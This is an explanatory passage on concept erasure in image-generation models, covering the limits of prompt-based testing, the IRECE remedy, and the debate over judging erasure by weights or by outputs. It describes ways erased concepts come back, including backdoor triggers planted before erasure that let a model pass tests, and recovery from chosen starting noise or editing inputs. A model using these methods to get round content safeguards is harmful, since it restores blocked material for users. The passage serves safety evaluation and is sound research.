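Even if no prompt in a thorough test brings the concept back, the model may not have lost it, partly because a test covers only a sample of prompts. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts all fail to produce the concept, the true rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 0.3% (about 3/1,000, with 95% confidence). A service that received a million such prompts could still produce up to 3,000 pictures of it. The limit also doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt, including those that a search would find.

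A model can still produce a blocked concept even when the obvious prompts for it no longer work. *Erased but Not Forgotten: How Backdoors Compromise Concept Erasure* (2026) found that someone who tampers with a model before the erasure can leave a secret trigger that still works afterwards. The model will pass any test that doesn't include the trigger.

Even if no text could make a model produce a blocked concept, that would not show the concept was gone. Xiang and colleagues found that models that resist nearly all text attacks can still rebuild pictures of the erased concept from suitable starting noise, with the check on the latent's size in place.

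Even if a model retains a blocked concept, preventing text prompts from producing it may be enough for a hosted service whose users can only type. The service chooses the starting noise and computes the text vectors with its own encoder, so users can't supply the inputs that produced the highest rates in M-ErasureBench.

This protection depends on the service staying as it is. Letting users upload a picture and edit part of it gives the model visual context, and Weng and colleagues note that editing tools commonly start from noise calculated from a picture. Personalisation features use learned text vectors. Using a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step was also enough to bring some concepts back with the original prompt. A developer who adds any of these has to retest the safeguard with the new input.

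### Judging the model or its output

Some researchers regard hidden knowledge as a failure in itself. Liu and Zhang argue that erasure should make a model incapable of producing the concept, whatever the prompt and even after small changes to the weights. The case is strongest for downloadable models, because developers can't control how people change them. People routinely retrain such models for harmless purposes, which might unintentionally bring back a concept that was only suppressed. The word "erasure" also suggests removal, so a method that only redirects prompts would mislead a buyer or regulator who takes the word literally.

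The other position is that a safeguard should be judged by what users can get the model to generate. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so developers who use it haven't promised to remove the concept. Some methods, such as SLD, depend on the model's own representation of the concept.

Weng and colleagues' own remedy, IRECE, also relies on such knowledge. At one denoising step it uses attention maps to find the region where the concept is forming, and replaces that region with fresh noise:

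x* = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ ξ

Here x is the latent, ξ is random noise, and M is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. When the starting noise came from the erased model, adding IRECE to erasure lowered the rates to 35.1% with ESD, 54.4% with UCE and 42.2% with Receler. IRECE helps because it acts on the image as it forms rather than on the prompt, but it can find the region only if the network behind the attention maps can still detect the concept.

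The two positions conflict less once the developer says who will control the model. On a hosted service, steering is enough if the model never shows users nudity, even if its weights still encode a great deal about it. For a downloadable model, it is reasonable to demand that the concept be removed. But *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses* concludes that even perfect filtering of a concept from the training data gives no protection once the weights are public, because people can train the model on that concept themselves.
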